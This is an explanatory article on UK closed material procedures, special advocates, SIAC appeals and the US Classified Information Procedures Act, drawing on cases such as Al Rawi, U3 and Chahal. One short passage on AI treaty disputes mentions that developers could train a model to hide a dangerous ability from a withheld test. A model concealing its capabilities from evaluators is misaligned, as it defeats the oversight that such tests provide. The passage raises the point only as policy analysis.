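# Closed Material Procedures, Special Advocates and Classified-Evidence Statutes, and Their Use in AI Disputes Between States

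## Why courts use evidence that one side cannot see

In a closed material procedure, a judge in the United Kingdom may base a decision partly on evidence that one party never sees. This evidence, called closed material, is usually government intelligence. The party who may not see it, called the excluded party, is typically an individual in a dispute with the government, such as a man fighting deportation or a former detainee suing the security services. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, argues for the excluded party in the closed hearings but does not take that party's instructions. All parties see the rest of the evidence, called open material.

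The United States uses a different procedure, which applies only to criminal trials. The *Classified Information Procedures Act* (CIPA, 1980) sets out how a judge should handle classified documents that bear on a prosecution. Among other things, it lets the government offer a substitution, meaning an unclassified summary or an admission of facts, in place of the document itself. The British and American systems resemble each other, but most of their differences arise because they were created to address different problems.

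### The rule

English lawyers use the name natural justice for the basic rules of a fair hearing. Under one of these rules, a court deciding a disputed issue may not consider material from one party unless all the other parties have had the chance to see it and respond. The High Court judge Martin Chamberlain restated the rule in *R (Ansari) v Chief Constable of North Wales Police* (2026). A few months later, Chamberlain (2026) repeated the passage in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, along with his description of closed proceedings as "a derogation from natural justice". He wrote that special advocates and similar safeguards exist to "attenuate the unfairness" of withholding material from a party, which implies that some unfairness remains.

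The rule concerns the parties, not the public. A judge can clear the press from the courtroom while both sides stay, hear everything and keep the same rights they would have in a public hearing. Lord Dyson drew this distinction in the lead judgment of the UK Supreme Court's *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others* (2011). Courts had long accepted that they could sometimes sit in private, but he thought excluding a litigant was quite different.

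Ansari's case illustrates what the departure means for the person who cannot see the evidence. He is a solicitor whom Hamas instructed in 2024 to ask the Home Secretary to lift the ban on the group. In August 2025 North Wales Police officers stopped him as he returned from a family holiday in Ireland, questioned him under counter-terrorism powers, and copied the contents of his phone. He challenged all of this in court. The judge allowed a closed procedure, in which a special advocate acted for him. Ansari then asked for a gist, a short statement of the secret case, even if disclosing it would damage national security.

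Ansari did not get a gist of the secret evidence, so he may never learn why the police wanted his phone. *Policing Disclosure* (Tan, 2026) gives the reasons: the police power does not depend on any allegation against the traveller, the copying placed no obligations on Ansari, and any prosecution would bring its own full protections. Chamberlain also refused to create a halfway measure, because the gist that courts order in more serious cases is already the least a person needs to mount an effective challenge. Anything less would reveal some of the government's secrets and still leave the hearing unfair.

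### What governments want to protect, and two ways of protecting it

Some evidence is kept secret to protect people. In a Parole Board case that reached the House of Lords in 2005, the Board withheld evidence from a prisoner and his lawyers because showing it to them would have put an informant at risk. Secrecy can also protect methods. A government that admits to intercepting one man's calls reveals something about what it can intercept, so the UK tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance works on the basis that the government will "neither confirm nor deny" that any took place. A good deal of the material also involves other governments. Tomkins (2014), in *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom*, points out that the files in *Al Rawi*, a damages claim by former Guantanamo detainees, would have dealt directly with how British and American intelligence services co-operate.

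If a judge agrees that a document must stay secret, the court can either exclude it for both sides or use it without showing it to one of them.

The older approach is to exclude secret evidence from the case, which UK law does through public interest immunity. After a submarine flooded and sank during tests, killing 99 men, their relatives sued the manufacturers, and the Admiralty certified that the plans could not be disclosed. In *Duncan v Cammell Laird* (1942) the House of Lords held that no court could question a minister's certificate. The relatives carried on without the plans and lost. Since *Conway v Rimmer* (1968), judges have made the decision instead of ministers. Today the public authority first asks whether the material is relevant, then whether disclosing it carries a real risk of serious harm to an important public interest, and then whether that harm outweighs the harm to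 justice from withholding it. If the authority decides that all three are true, it gives the court a certificate. The judge then decides whether to allow the material to be withheld, and considers whether something short of full disclosure, such as a redacted copy, would do.

If the claim to immunity succeeds, neither the parties nor the court may rely on the document. In a closed material procedure, the government relies on the document, the judge reads it and the special advocate argues about it, but the excluded party cannot see it. Lord Dyson called the closed procedure "the very antithesis" of immunity. For example, an informer's report might place a man at a meeting. Under immunity, the judge decides as if the report did not exist, and the government may lose a case it deserved to win. Under a closed procedure, the judge may find against the man because of the meeting, and the man may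 never learn that it was mentioned.

Tomkins adds another difference. Under public interest immunity, the court weighs secrecy against justice. In the deportation and counter-terrorism cases for which Parliament first created closed procedures, nobody weighs the two. Material that counts as sensitive stays closed unless the special advocate persuades the court that secrecy is unnecessary.

### From an advisory panel to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission

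The UK adopted closed material procedures because it lost a case that Karamjit Singh Chahal brought to the European Court of Human Rights. Chahal, an Indian citizen and a leading figure among Sikhs in Britain, had lived in the country since 1971. In August 1990 the Home Secretary decided to deport him on national security grounds and detained him, and he was still in custody six years later.

People facing deportation could normally appeal, but in national security cases they got an advisory panel instead. An appeal court judge chaired Chahal's panel, which saw the secret evidence. The Home Office sent Chahal an outline of the accusations, including that he had supplied funds and equipment to terrorists in Punjab, but told him nothing about the sources or the evidence. He could speak and call witnesses but could not bring a lawyer. He never saw the panel's advice to the Home Secretary, who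 was free to ignore it.

In *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that such a panel was not a court, and that the UK had therefore breached Chahal's right to have a court review his detention. It also found the panel an inadequate remedy for his separate complaint that he risked torture in India. The judges accepted that a state must sometimes rely on secret evidence in such cases, but they objected to a government escaping effective control by the courts whenever it invoked national security. They pointed to Canada, where, according to the account they had received, a federal judge heard all the evidence in private, the person concerned got a summary, and a security-cleared lawyer instructed by the court cross-examined the witnesses in that person's absence.

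That account came from human rights organisations, including Amnesty International and Liberty, that had intervened on Chahal's side. Tomkins notes the irony that campaigners suggested the device to the Court, the Court hinted at it to the UK, and the UK adopted it. He also reports the legal scholar David Jenkins's criticism that the Court "only superficially understood" the Canadian system and overlooked persistent problems with its fairness.

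The UK Parliament's *Special Immigration Appeals Commission Act 1997*, passed in December of that year, created the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC). SIAC hears appeals against deportation and certain other immigration decisions that ministers take on national security grounds, and now also hears appeals against loss of citizenship. Section 6 allows a law officer of the government (in England and Wales, the Attorney General) to appoint someone, known as a special advocate, to represent the appellant's interests when the Commission excludes both the appellant and their lawyers from proceedings.

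Closed procedures were an improvement for someone in Chahal's position, who before 1997 had no lawyer in the room and no binding decision. It is easy to forget, when reading later criticism of these procedures, that they gave people more of a hearing than they had been getting when they were introduced into British law.

Parliament then extended closed material procedures to the detention of foreign terrorism suspects under a 2001 Act, to control orders (restrictions that ministers could place on suspects without a criminal conviction) from 2005, and to financial restrictions from 2008. By 2010, according to a parliamentary committee that Tomkins cites, special advocates were available in twenty-one kinds of proceeding.

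### *Al Rawi* and the Act of 2013

*Al Rawi* was about whether judges could extend the procedure on their own authority. The claimants brought ordinary civil claims for damages, alleging that MI5, MI6 and several government departments had been complicit in their detention and ill-treatment abroad. The government said that much of its defence was secret and asked for a closed procedure. It estimated that it held 250,000 relevant documents, that it might need to claim immunity for as many as 140,000 of them, and that sorting them could take three years.

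The government's counsel, Jonathan Crow, had serious arguments against public interest immunity. Excluding relevant evidence makes a wrong result more likely. A government that loses its immunity claim must either reveal the secret or concede the point, even when the secret would have cleared the government. In extreme cases, a judge may decide that the case cannot be tried at all. This had happened once, in *Carnduff v Rock* (2001), when a police informer sued for payment and the Court of Appeal struck out his claim because trying it would have exposed confidential police information. Tomkins thinks the decision was almost certainly wrong, because the court considered none of the leading cases on immunity and never asked whether redaction would have been enough.

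Lord Kerr gave the best short answer to Crow. A judge who sees everything will not necessarily reach a fairer result, because evidence has to withstand challenge before it is worth much: "Evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead." I think the force of both men's arguments depends on what the excluded party could have told the court. Lord Dyson conceded that a litigant who knows nothing about the events in the closed material may have little to add to what a special advocate can do. But the judge may be unable to tell when this is so. Lord Dyson also thought the proposal favoured the side holding the documents, because only that side knows whether a closed procedure would help it.

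The government settled the claims in November 2010 for a sum later revealed to be £20 million plus legal expenses, but the Supreme Court still ruled on the principle and dismissed the government's appeal. The justices agreed on little else. Three, including Lord Dyson, held that only Parliament could authorise a closed procedure in an ordinary civil claim. Three others would have let judges order one in narrow circumstances, when the case could not otherwise be tried.

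So the government asked Parliament to allow closed procedures. Its consultation paper of October 2011 referred to 27 pending cases in which sensitive material was central, but gave few details. Fifty-seven special advocates signed a response calling closed procedures "inherently unfair". Under pressure, ministers let David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, read the files in seven of the cases, which they had chosen. He concluded that closed procedures should be available for a "small but indeterminate category" of claims. Parliament's human rights committee considered the same argument and was not convinced.

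The Justice and Security Act 2013 made closed procedures available in civil cases generally, but only for material whose disclosure would damage national security. Any party may apply. The judge may allow a closed procedure only if a party would otherwise have to disclose sensitive material and the procedure is "in the interests of the fair and effective administration of justice". The House of Lords had added stricter wording that would have made the procedure a last resort, but the Commons removed it. Tomkins argued in 2014 that judges should read the Act as if that wording were still there, and the first High Court decision under the Act gave some support to that reading.

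Courts now hear claims like *Al Rawi* under this Act. In *Al-Libi*, Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, alleges that MI5 and MI6 sent questions for his interrogators to ask while the CIA was torturing him. Both sides consented to a closed procedure in June 2024.

### Graymail and the American Act

In the United States, by contrast, the government feared what a defendant might reveal in court. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024), describes graymail as a defendant's attempt to obtain or introduce classified information only slightly connected to the case, so that prosecutors will drop the charges rather than risk exposing it. The term is a little unfair to defendants, because a former official on trial for something he did at work may need classified papers for an honest defence. Prosecutors then face the same choice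 between disclosing the information and dropping the charges.

*The Use of Classified Information in Litigation* (1978) records three days of hearings held by a subcommittee of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in March 1978. The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) became law in October 1980. Its main purpose is to settle disputes over classified evidence before trial. A defendant who expects to reveal classified information must give written notice, and at the government's request the judge rules in advance on what the defence may use. If the judge finds an item admissible, the government can propose a substitution, which the judge must accept if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense". If the substitution fails that test, the Attorney General can still block disclosure, but the judge must then dismiss the charges or, if dismissal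 would not serve the interests of justice, impose another remedy, such as dropping particular counts or deciding the disputed issue against the government.

The UK procedure lets the state rely on hidden evidence to win its case, whereas the US statute, CIPA, mainly governs what the defence may obtain and reveal. No section of CIPA provides for a hearing on guilt from which the defendant and all the defence lawyers are absent. If an American prosecutor insists on keeping secret something the defence needs, and there is no fair substitute, the prosecution's case suffers.

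In some cases under the US Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA), judges have required defendants to obtain a security clearance, and have barred those who failed from seeing material that their cleared counsel could read. Cleared counsel are the accused's own lawyers, who hold a clearance and are under orders not to pass secrets to the client. The Congressional Research Service also records a proposal to keep classified evidence from a jury unless the defendant has received it. Presumably its sponsors did not think the Act already guaranteed that. CIPA does not apply to civil cases, where the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out, which sometimes ends the case.

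### The same problem with an AI test

A dispute between states over an AI agreement could depend on evidence that one side cannot see. Suppose two governments have agreed not to deploy models with a certain dangerous ability, and one accuses the other based on a withheld test, an evaluation whose tasks or methods the accuser keeps secret from the party whose model it tested. Some of the reasons for secrecy would be familiar, since the tasks might reveal what the accuser knows about weapons or how it got access to the model. Tests also have to be kept secret to stay accurate, because a developer who has seen the tasks can train a model to do well on them or to hide the ability they look for. Excluding the result might leave no accusation at all, but relying on it in secret would mean asking a government to accept a finding against itself that its own scientists had no chance to check, even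 though they might be the only people who could spot an innocent explanation, such as a badly designed task or a misread answer.

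## How an appeal runs in the UK's Special Immigration Appeals Commission

SIAC has its own procedural rules, *The Special Immigration Appeals Commission (Procedure) Rules 2003*, which Lord Irvine made as Lord Chancellor and ministers have amended several times. The amendments since April 2015 have not changed the rules on closed material. *Amendments to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (Procedure) Rules 2003*, from 2018, covers bail and onward appeals, and *The Nationality and Borders Act 2022 (Consequential Amendments) Regulations 2022* adds a type of case to the definitions. The largest change, in 2023, set up a separate procedure for removing people's citizenship without telling them.

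The parties also follow a timetable that Mr Justice Flaux (2016), then SIAC's chairman, set in his *Practice Note for Proceedings before SIAC*. It still applies unless SIAC directs otherwise, according to Judiciary UK's *Practice notes for proceedings before SIAC*, a page updated in February 2025.

The appeal of a woman the courts call U3 illustrates most of the steps. She was a British citizen who lived with her husband and children in ISIL territory in Syria between 2014 and 2017. In April 2017 the Home Secretary notified her that she would lose her citizenship, on the grounds that she had aligned herself with ISIL and her return would endanger national security. SIAC dismissed her appeal in March 2022, and the UK Supreme Court dismissed her final appeal in *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025).

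### The decision and the panel

A Home Secretary may remove someone's citizenship if satisfied that this is "conducive to the public good". In U3's case, the Home Secretary also certified that she had relied partly on information she believed should not become public. That certificate sent the appeal to SIAC instead of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears ordinary immigration appeals. She did not need a judge's permission, so she, a party to the dispute, chose a forum where she could use evidence that U3 could not see. However, the certificate decides only where the appeal goes, and SIAC still rules on which documents stay closed.

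U3 received a notice, but *The Special Immigration Appeals Commission (Procedure) (Amendment) Rules 2023* let the Home Secretary ask SIAC to approve a decision to remove citizenship without one. SIAC must decide within 14 days, on paper, with the Home Secretary as the only party. Possible reasons for giving no notice include national security, an investigation into serious crime and the UK's relationship with another country.

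Three members hear an appeal. According to a judgment in the legal database BAILII, at least one must have held high judicial office and at least one must be a current or former immigration judge. The third usually has specialist knowledge, and some members used to work in intelligence. One of the panels listed in the Court of Appeal's *D5 & Ors v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) consisted of Martin Chamberlain (the judge in Ansari's case), Upper Tribunal Judge Rimington and Neil Jacobsen.

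The Lord Chancellor, a government minister, appoints the members and the chairman. Mr Justice Swift has been chairman since October 2025, according to Judiciary UK's *Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission (POAC)* (2025). Ministerial appointment looks awkward because a minister is always a party to the case. But Judiciary UK's *Fee-Paid Member of the Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (2020) says part-time members serve five-year terms that renew automatically, so they should not lose their post over an unwelcome ruling. A more practical weakness is that SIAC cannot add members to its own panel. If a case depends on a subject that none of the three members knows, they have to learn it from the witnesses, who in a closed hearing will usually be the government's.

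### The first exchange of documents

Under rule 8, an appellant has five working days to appeal if in immigration detention, ten working days if at liberty in the UK, and 28 days if abroad. SIAC can extend these limits if special circumstances would make it unjust not to. The notice of appeal must give grounds and reasons, and the appellant needs SIAC's permission to change the grounds later. These requirements are hard to meet for appellants, who may know little more about the case against them than what is in the decision letter.

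Within 21 days of receiving the notice of appeal, the Home Secretary must produce an open and a closed summary of the issues. She must also give the appellant a redacted version of the advice on which the minister acted, and give the special advocates the complete version. Flaux requires the parties to set out the issues in a table precise enough to be useful, and warns that SIAC may refuse to consider issues that they leave out. The warning helps to stop cases losing focus, but it is harder on appellants, who have to define the issues using only the open part of the case.

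Rule 10 then requires the Home Secretary to file a statement of the evidence the government relies on, together with any exculpatory material "of which he is aware", meaning anything that damages the government's case or supports the appellant's. The special advocate receives everything filed, but the appellant receives only what the Home Secretary does not object to disclosing.

### The search for material that helps the appellant

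What the Home Secretary must hand over depends on what she is "aware" of, which Flaux defined broadly. The Home Secretary counts as aware of any relevant material that she actually considered, and of any that the Home Office, MI5 or MI6 holds or has held. The same can apply to material held by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and by the Foreign Office, at least where the appellant's safety on return is in issue for the latter. She must hand over helpful material even if it was obtained by torture, and her solicitor must confirm in writing that she has met these obligations.

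The Home Secretary has a second duty only if the appellant files evidence. She must then make "a reasonable search" for more exculpatory material and tell the appellant the extent of the search, leaving out anything too sensitive to disclose. Rule 10A lists the factors that decide what is reasonable, such as the number of documents, the cost of retrieving them and how significant they are likely to be. The appellant or the special advocate can ask SIAC to order the government to provide further information. SIAC may do so if the information is necessary to decide the appeal and the government can provide it without disproportionate cost, time or effort.

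Making the search depend on the appellant's evidence helps officials know what to look for, for example if he says he was at his cousin's wedding on the day in question. But he has to commit himself to an account before he knows the case against him, and if he files no evidence, he gets no search. Flaux accepted that an appellant may be ignorant of "most or all of the key allegations", and concluded that the government should therefore be even more thorough in its first disclosure. The people searching also work for the other side. An official who is convinced that the man is dangerous may overlook a document that would have cleared him, and nobody else has the access to the files needed to catch the mistake.

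### The special advocate and the disclosure hearing

When an appeal arrives, rule 34 requires the Home Secretary to notify the government's law officer if she plans to oppose it and withhold material. The law officer, who is a member of the government, may then appoint a special advocate to argue against the government, but does not have to. The government has a strong reason to see that one is appointed, because rule 37 forbids the Home Secretary to rely on closed material without a special advocate. After receiving the closed material, the special advocate needs SIAC's permission to discuss the case with the appellant.

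The definition of closed material has widened. Under rule 37 as Lord Irvine first made it in 2003, the term covered only material the Home Secretary wished to rely on. By 2015 it covered anything she would otherwise have to disclose to the appellant but objected to disclosing, including documents that help the appellant. A special advocate may therefore hold a document that undermines the government's case without the appellant knowing it exists.

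The Home Secretary must give SIAC and the special advocate the closed material and her reasons for withholding it. If she can do so safely, she must also give the appellant a version of the material. The lawyers then negotiate and file a schedule of the items they still disagree about at least seven days before the hearing. Flaux wrote that this co-operation greatly helps SIAC, and told the parties to leave enough time for it.

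If the special advocate challenges the objection, rule 38 normally requires a hearing, which the appellant and the appellant's own lawyers may not attend. SIAC, not the minister, decides the matter, but it must uphold the objection if it considers that disclosure would be contrary to the public interest. Under rule 4, that includes harm to national security, international relations, the detection and prevention of crime, or the public interest in any other way. SIAC must also satisfy itself that it has enough material to decide the case properly, but its duty to protect secrets takes priority.

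Nicholas Blake, then a special advocate, told Parliament's human rights committee that because nobody weighs secrecy against fairness, when there is a ton of reasons for disclosure and a feather against it, "the feather beats the ton" (quoted in a briefing by the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association, ILPA, 2013). He was particularly worried about foreign relations, for instance when the UK negotiates assurances that another government will not mistreat a person it wants to deport. The best argument for the strict test is probably that agents and foreign governments need to know in advance that an appellant's sympathetic case will not lead a judge to reveal their information. This argument is stronger for protecting an informant's name than for preventing embarrassment to a foreign ministry, but the rule treats the two alike.

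If SIAC upholds the objection, it must consider ordering a summary for the appellant. If SIAC rejects the objection, the Home Secretary can still withhold the document, but SIAC may then stop her relying on it or require her to make concessions.

### What special advocates see in a review

SIAC also hears reviews, which are narrower than appeals, from people whom the Home Secretary has refused citizenship or excluded from the UK. In a review, the government has no duty to search for exculpatory material, but Rule 10B requires it to file the evidence it relies on and material "relevant to the issues".

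In 2014 five people who had been refused citizenship, and Habib Ignaoua, whom the Home Secretary had excluded from the country, were seeking reviews of this kind. In these cases an official writes a report summarising the intelligence, and the minister or another official makes the decision based on that report. SIAC ordered the government to give the special advocates all the relevant material that had been available to the report's author. The government objected that the report was enough, given the government's general duty of candour, which requires public authorities to be open with a court reviewing their decisions.

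Three judges, sitting as a Divisional Court of the High Court, settled the dispute in *The Secretary of State for the Home Department v The Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (2015). Sir Brian Leveson agreed with SIAC that the report alone was not enough. In an ordinary case the claimant could point out what a report had left out or got wrong, but here the claimant could not see the report, and the special advocate could not ask the claimant about it. Without the underlying material, he wrote, the rationality of the assessment would be "untestable". But he thought SIAC had gone too far if it meant to require everything the report's author could have looked up, which might be everything the government knew about the person.

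The government must therefore disclose the material that the author used to establish the facts or justify the conclusions. For old decisions that officials have since re-analysed, it may instead disclose whatever material it considers sufficient to support them, provided the material existed at the time of the decision. If that material is not enough, the government loses the review. Under the duty of candour, the government must also disclose anything that might undermine its evidence or help the claimant.

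Under this ruling, a special advocate can detect when an author has misread a source. It is much harder to detect when the author never opened the right file, because the special advocate then depends on the government to find the missing document and recognise that it matters. The option for old decisions also lets officials justify a refusal with documents that nobody relied on when making it. Leveson acknowledged this criticism but replied that a successful claimant would only get a fresh decision, in which the government could use the same documents.

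The parties could not agree on what the ruling required, so the court issued a formal declaration six weeks later. In the High Court's judgment, Leveson explained that parts of the March closed judgment supported the declaration's wording, and that a closed note identified those parts for the government. The people seeking the reviews could not read the closed judgment or the note.

### Open and closed hearings, and two judgments

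SIAC must exclude the appellant and their lawyers from any part of the main hearing where it considers this necessary to prevent harmful disclosure. Flaux instructed SIAC to presume that witnesses will give evidence in open session unless secrecy or their own safety requires otherwise. After a closed session, the government's lawyers and the special advocates try to agree on what SIAC can tell the appellant about it. SIAC can consider evidence that an ordinary court would not admit. This suits intelligence work, which relies heavily on second-hand reports, but it also lets in material that is hard to test even when both sides can see it.

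U3's hearing shows how open and closed evidence combine. An MI5 officer testified for the Home Secretary. U3 testified that her first husband had abused and controlled her, that she had known little about ISIL when she travelled, and that she had never shared its ideology. SIAC accepted that he had subjected her to serious violence and coercive control, but found that she could still make reasoned decisions. It did not believe that she had known as little about ISIL as she claimed. It thought her evidence strongly supported her claim that she had soon become disillusioned and would have left Syria if she could. But closed evidence could cast doubt on this, and she never learned what that evidence was. It may have been decisive or trivial, and she might have had a good explanation for it.

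Rule 47 requires SIAC to give the parties a written decision with as many of its reasons as it can safely include. If it has to leave some out, it writes a separate closed judgment for the Home Secretary and the special advocate. The Home Secretary sees the open judgment before the appellant does and has five days to ask for changes that would protect secret information. The special advocate can oppose those changes and can also ask SIAC to move passages from the closed judgment into the open one. The Home Secretary's review does not reopen the result, but it gives the government a say in how much an unsuccessful appellant learns about why they lost.

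### How far SIAC can overrule the Home Secretary

U3 argued that SIAC should decide for itself, on the balance of probabilities, whether she had aligned herself with ISIL. She said SIAC should allow the appeal and send the case back for a new decision if the Home Secretary had got an important fact wrong. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

Lord Reed's first reason was that a risk is a possibility, which can be real even when nobody can prove the facts behind it. In an example he borrowed from an earlier case, air-raid wardens in 1940 receive five unconfirmed sightings of aircraft that might be enemy bombers. None of the sightings is more likely than not to be right, but the wardens should still sound the alarm. His second reason was that Parliament gave the decision to the Home Secretary, who answers to Parliament and takes advice from serving intelligence officers. Those officers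 know an informant's record and motives better than SIAC can, even with former intelligence staff on its panel. He concluded that SIAC should give "very considerable weight" to the Home Secretary's assessment.

SIAC must therefore ask whether the evidence as a whole provides "a rational basis" for the decision. Suppose the Home Secretary says that a woman went to Syria and she denies it. If SIAC thinks she is probably telling the truth, the decision can still stand, because a substantial chance that she is a terrorist may justify it. If SIAC finds no real possibility that she went, and the decision depended on it, the appeal succeeds. If the evidence is weak but leaves a real possibility that she went, SIAC takes that weakness into account when it considers the case as a whole. It can also allow an appeal for bias, bad faith or legal error, or because the Home Secretary misunderstood an established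 and relevant fact.

Even so, SIAC has more power than a court in an ordinary judicial review. It can consider evidence that did not exist when the Home Secretary made the decision, and officials update their assessment in response to what the appellant says. It also decides some facts for itself, including whether a person would become stateless and how a decision would affect their children.

JUSTICE, a legal charity that intervened in the case, argued for a stricter approach because U3 had no chance to put her side before she lost her citizenship. It said that SIAC should allow the appeal if she later produced important new evidence, unless the result would inevitably have been the same. Lord Reed replied that the updated assessment already dealt with this. That is only a partial answer, because the officials who update the assessment work for the department that made the original decision.

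The European Court of Human Rights approved SIAC's procedure in 2014, partly because it understood that SIAC formed its own view of whether the Home Secretary's decision was correct. Lord Reed held that the procedure still meets European standards, although he described a narrower role for SIAC. The European court also noted a case in which SIAC had rejected the government's claim that a man was a security risk, so SIAC's scrutiny can change the outcome. But that case came before the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Begum*, which set the approach that *U3* confirmed. Under that approach, an appellant who cannot see part of the evidence must also do more than show that the conclusion drawn from it is probably wrong.

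### The test in ordinary civil cases

In an ordinary civil case, a judge has to approve a closed material procedure before it can begin. Under section 6 of the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, a minister can apply for one even without being a party to the case, and the judge can also act without an application. The judge must find that a party would otherwise have to disclose sensitive material and that a closed procedure would serve justice. The Act's explanatory notes describe this ruling as only an "in principle" decision, and the judge considers particular documents later. Under section 7, the judge must keep the ruling under review and can revoke it.

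The second condition lets judges refuse a closed procedure, but they have not read it as making closed procedures a last resort. A minister must consider claiming public interest immunity before applying, but according to WLR Daily's *CF v Security Service and others* (2013), the judge can approve a closed procedure before anyone has made such a claim. In the Court of Appeal's *Sarkandi & Ors, R (On the Application Of) v Secretary of State* (2015), people whom the UK had proposed for European sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme challenged the proposal by judicial review and objected to a closed procedure. The New Law Journal's *R (on the application of Sarkandi and others) v Secretary of State* (2015) reports that the court found both conditions were met and dismissed their appeal.

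SIAC can close material to protect foreign relations or prevent crime as well as to protect national security, whereas the 2013 Act covers only national security. SIAC's regime is also easier for the government to use, because a minister's certificate is enough to bring an appeal before SIAC and, as ILPA pointed out, the minister need not consider public interest immunity first. The 2013 Act covers more kinds of case, since it applies to civil claims generally in the higher courts, and claimants can use it as well as the government. Once a civil judge has allowed a closed procedure, the two regimes become much more alike. Under section 8 of the Act, a judge who finds that disclosing a document would damage national security must allow the government to withhold it, however badly the other side needs it.

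## What a special advocate can and cannot do

In a closed hearing, the special advocate is the only person arguing against the government. The advocate first tries to get closed material released so that the excluded party can answer it, then challenges whatever stays closed by cross-examining witnesses, calling evidence and making submissions to the judge. The current High Court rules let special advocates question witnesses only in hearings from which the excluded party is absent. In open hearings, the excluded party's own lawyer, known as the open representative, questions witnesses.

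### Arguing for disclosure

In the High Court, as in SIAC, the special advocate and the government's lawyers negotiate over what to release, and the judge rules on whatever they cannot settle. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, described the compromises they reach in his review of the 2013 Act, *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (Ministry of Justice, 2022). They may agree to black out a name and release the rest, or to summarise the point in a gist. The court can also approve a question that directs the excluded party to an issue without revealing why it matters.

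Special advocates told Ouseley that government lawyers tended to withhold whole documents and leave it to the advocates to suggest what could be disclosed. He did not decide whether they were right. The special advocate Angus McCullough had described a similar habit in control order cases to Parliament's human rights committee in 2010, in evidence reproduced in Worthington's *Control Orders*. Late disclosure wastes time and also prevents the advocate from discussing the released document with the excluded party, because the two can talk freely only until the advocate receives the closed material.

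### Testing what stays closed

A special advocate can do much with the documents alone, such as showing that two reports contradict each other or that an official has inferred more than a source supports. Cross-examination is harder because a barrister in an ordinary trial can ask the client whether a surprising answer is true, but a special advocate cannot. Ouseley pointed out, however, that claimants often have nothing useful to say about the closed issues.

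Special advocates have hardly used their power to call evidence. Ouseley knew of one case under the 2013 Act in which they had called expert witnesses, and of none in which an ordinary witness had testified for a claimant in closed session. The advocates described the power as largely illusory. This is unsurprising, since they cannot ask the claimant, who is the person most likely to know of a helpful witness.

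Sometimes the closed material shows that the claimant has sued the wrong defendant, and naming the right one in open court would reveal a secret. The advocate then knows whom the claimant should be suing, but the claimant does not. Ouseley accepted that this had happened and recommended letting courts add a defendant named only in the closed part of the case.

Special advocates have also played little part in settlements, although all but one of the damages claims that Ouseley examined were settled. When advocates asked to attend mediation, the government routinely objected that they might accidentally reveal closed evidence. Its own lawyers can therefore negotiate with full knowledge of that evidence against opponents who have seen none of it. Ouseley thought this potentially unfair and recommended that advocates attend if the open representatives want them there, so that they can tell the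 government's side privately when it is overstating its case.

### The ban on contact

A special advocate is not responsible to the excluded party, as Chamberlain put it in *Al-Libi*, and the two do not have an ordinary lawyer-client relationship.

Before the government serves the closed material, the advocate may speak freely to the excluded party and the open representative. After that, the advocate may discuss the case only with the court, the government's lawyers and the Attorney General, and may deal with other people only on administrative matters. The excluded party can still write to the advocate through the open representative, but the advocate needs permission to do more than acknowledge receipt. If there are two special advocates, the government sometimes serves the material on just one so that the other can keep talking to the excluded party. The two cannot then discuss the closed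 material with each other.

The ban exists because an advocate could give away a secret by accident. Suppose an informer has reported on a dinner that six people attended. If the advocate asks the client about the dinner, the client learns that the government knows about it and can start working out who talked. Ouseley thought that even a silence or a gesture could reveal something, although he had seen no evidence that any special advocate had accidentally disclosed a secret. This is only weak evidence against the ban, since the advocates were working under it.

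The British lawyer Ian Macdonald, a former special advocate, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the ban was the system's fundamental fault. He said it often leaves the advocate unable to challenge the closed material at all (transcript on openparliament.ca).

### Asking for permission

An advocate who wants to contact the excluded party after service can ask the court for permission. Under the High Court rules, the court must show the government the proposed message, and the government may object to its content or form. If the advocate contests the objection, the judge normally holds a hearing without the excluded party. The judge must block the message if it would reveal information in a way that damages national security, however much the party's reply might help the defence. SIAC's rules are similar.

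Advocates do make requests, often to discuss procedure or advise on an appeal. The government complained to Ouseley that advocates were increasingly using requests to try to open up closed material. But advocates have little reason to seek permission to ask about the secret evidence itself, because the most useful questions would usually reveal it. The judge would have to refuse, and the request would have shown the other side which part of its case looked weak.

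Special advocates told Ouseley that the government sometimes blocked even their general comments on settlement because the comments revealed something about the strength of the closed case. They said it blocked optimistic advice more often than pessimistic advice. If so, claimants were more likely to hear that they should settle than that they should hold out. Ouseley saw no objection to an advocate giving a general view of the odds without reasons, since the government's settlement offer would reveal about as much.

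Harmless messages have two easier routes. One is a confidential channel in which government staff outside the team fighting the case check the message and pass it on without involving the court. The other is the government's consent. The High Court rule, as given in *Special advocate* (2016), allowed a substantive reply only if the court directed it, but the current rule also allows contact that the government's side expressly agrees to. Ouseley had recommended this change because the lawyers were already doing it informally. These routes save time when the message concerns scheduling or purely legal points, but the government still controls what gets through. They can also be slow. In 2012 a minister promised that the government would use its best endeavours to answer procedural requests within 24 hours, and the advocates said it had missed this target.

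### The Afghan data-breach cases

The ban had its most extreme effect in a group of cases about Afghans seeking to move to the UK. Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *Appeals arising from Ministry of Defence dataset breaches* (2026) sets out the history. In February 2022 a breach at the Ministry of Defence exposed the personal and contact details of people who had applied for relocation under a scheme connected with British operations in Afghanistan. They and their families risked ill-treatment or death if the Taliban found them. In September 2023 the ministry obtained a super-injunction, which in this case barred disclosure of both the breach and the order itself. The courts expected to need it for four months, but it lasted until July 2025.

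Meanwhile, applicants were bringing court cases about relocation. The breach may have put them in greater danger, which could have strengthened their claims, but nobody was allowed to tell them about it. The courts used a closed procedure so that special advocates could represent the applicants on this issue.

In most closed cases, the excluded party can guess what the secret evidence is about and tell the advocate something useful before contact between them is restricted. These applicants had no reason to mention a data breach they had never heard of. Their advocates could not ask them about threats since the breach or warn them to move house. The secrecy had an unusually good justification, because it was meant to protect the people on the list, possibly including the applicants. Lord Justice Peter Jackson still called the length of the secrecy "an extraordinary departure from the principle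 of open justice". He said the lack of any public scrutiny made the government's duty of candour exceptionally important.

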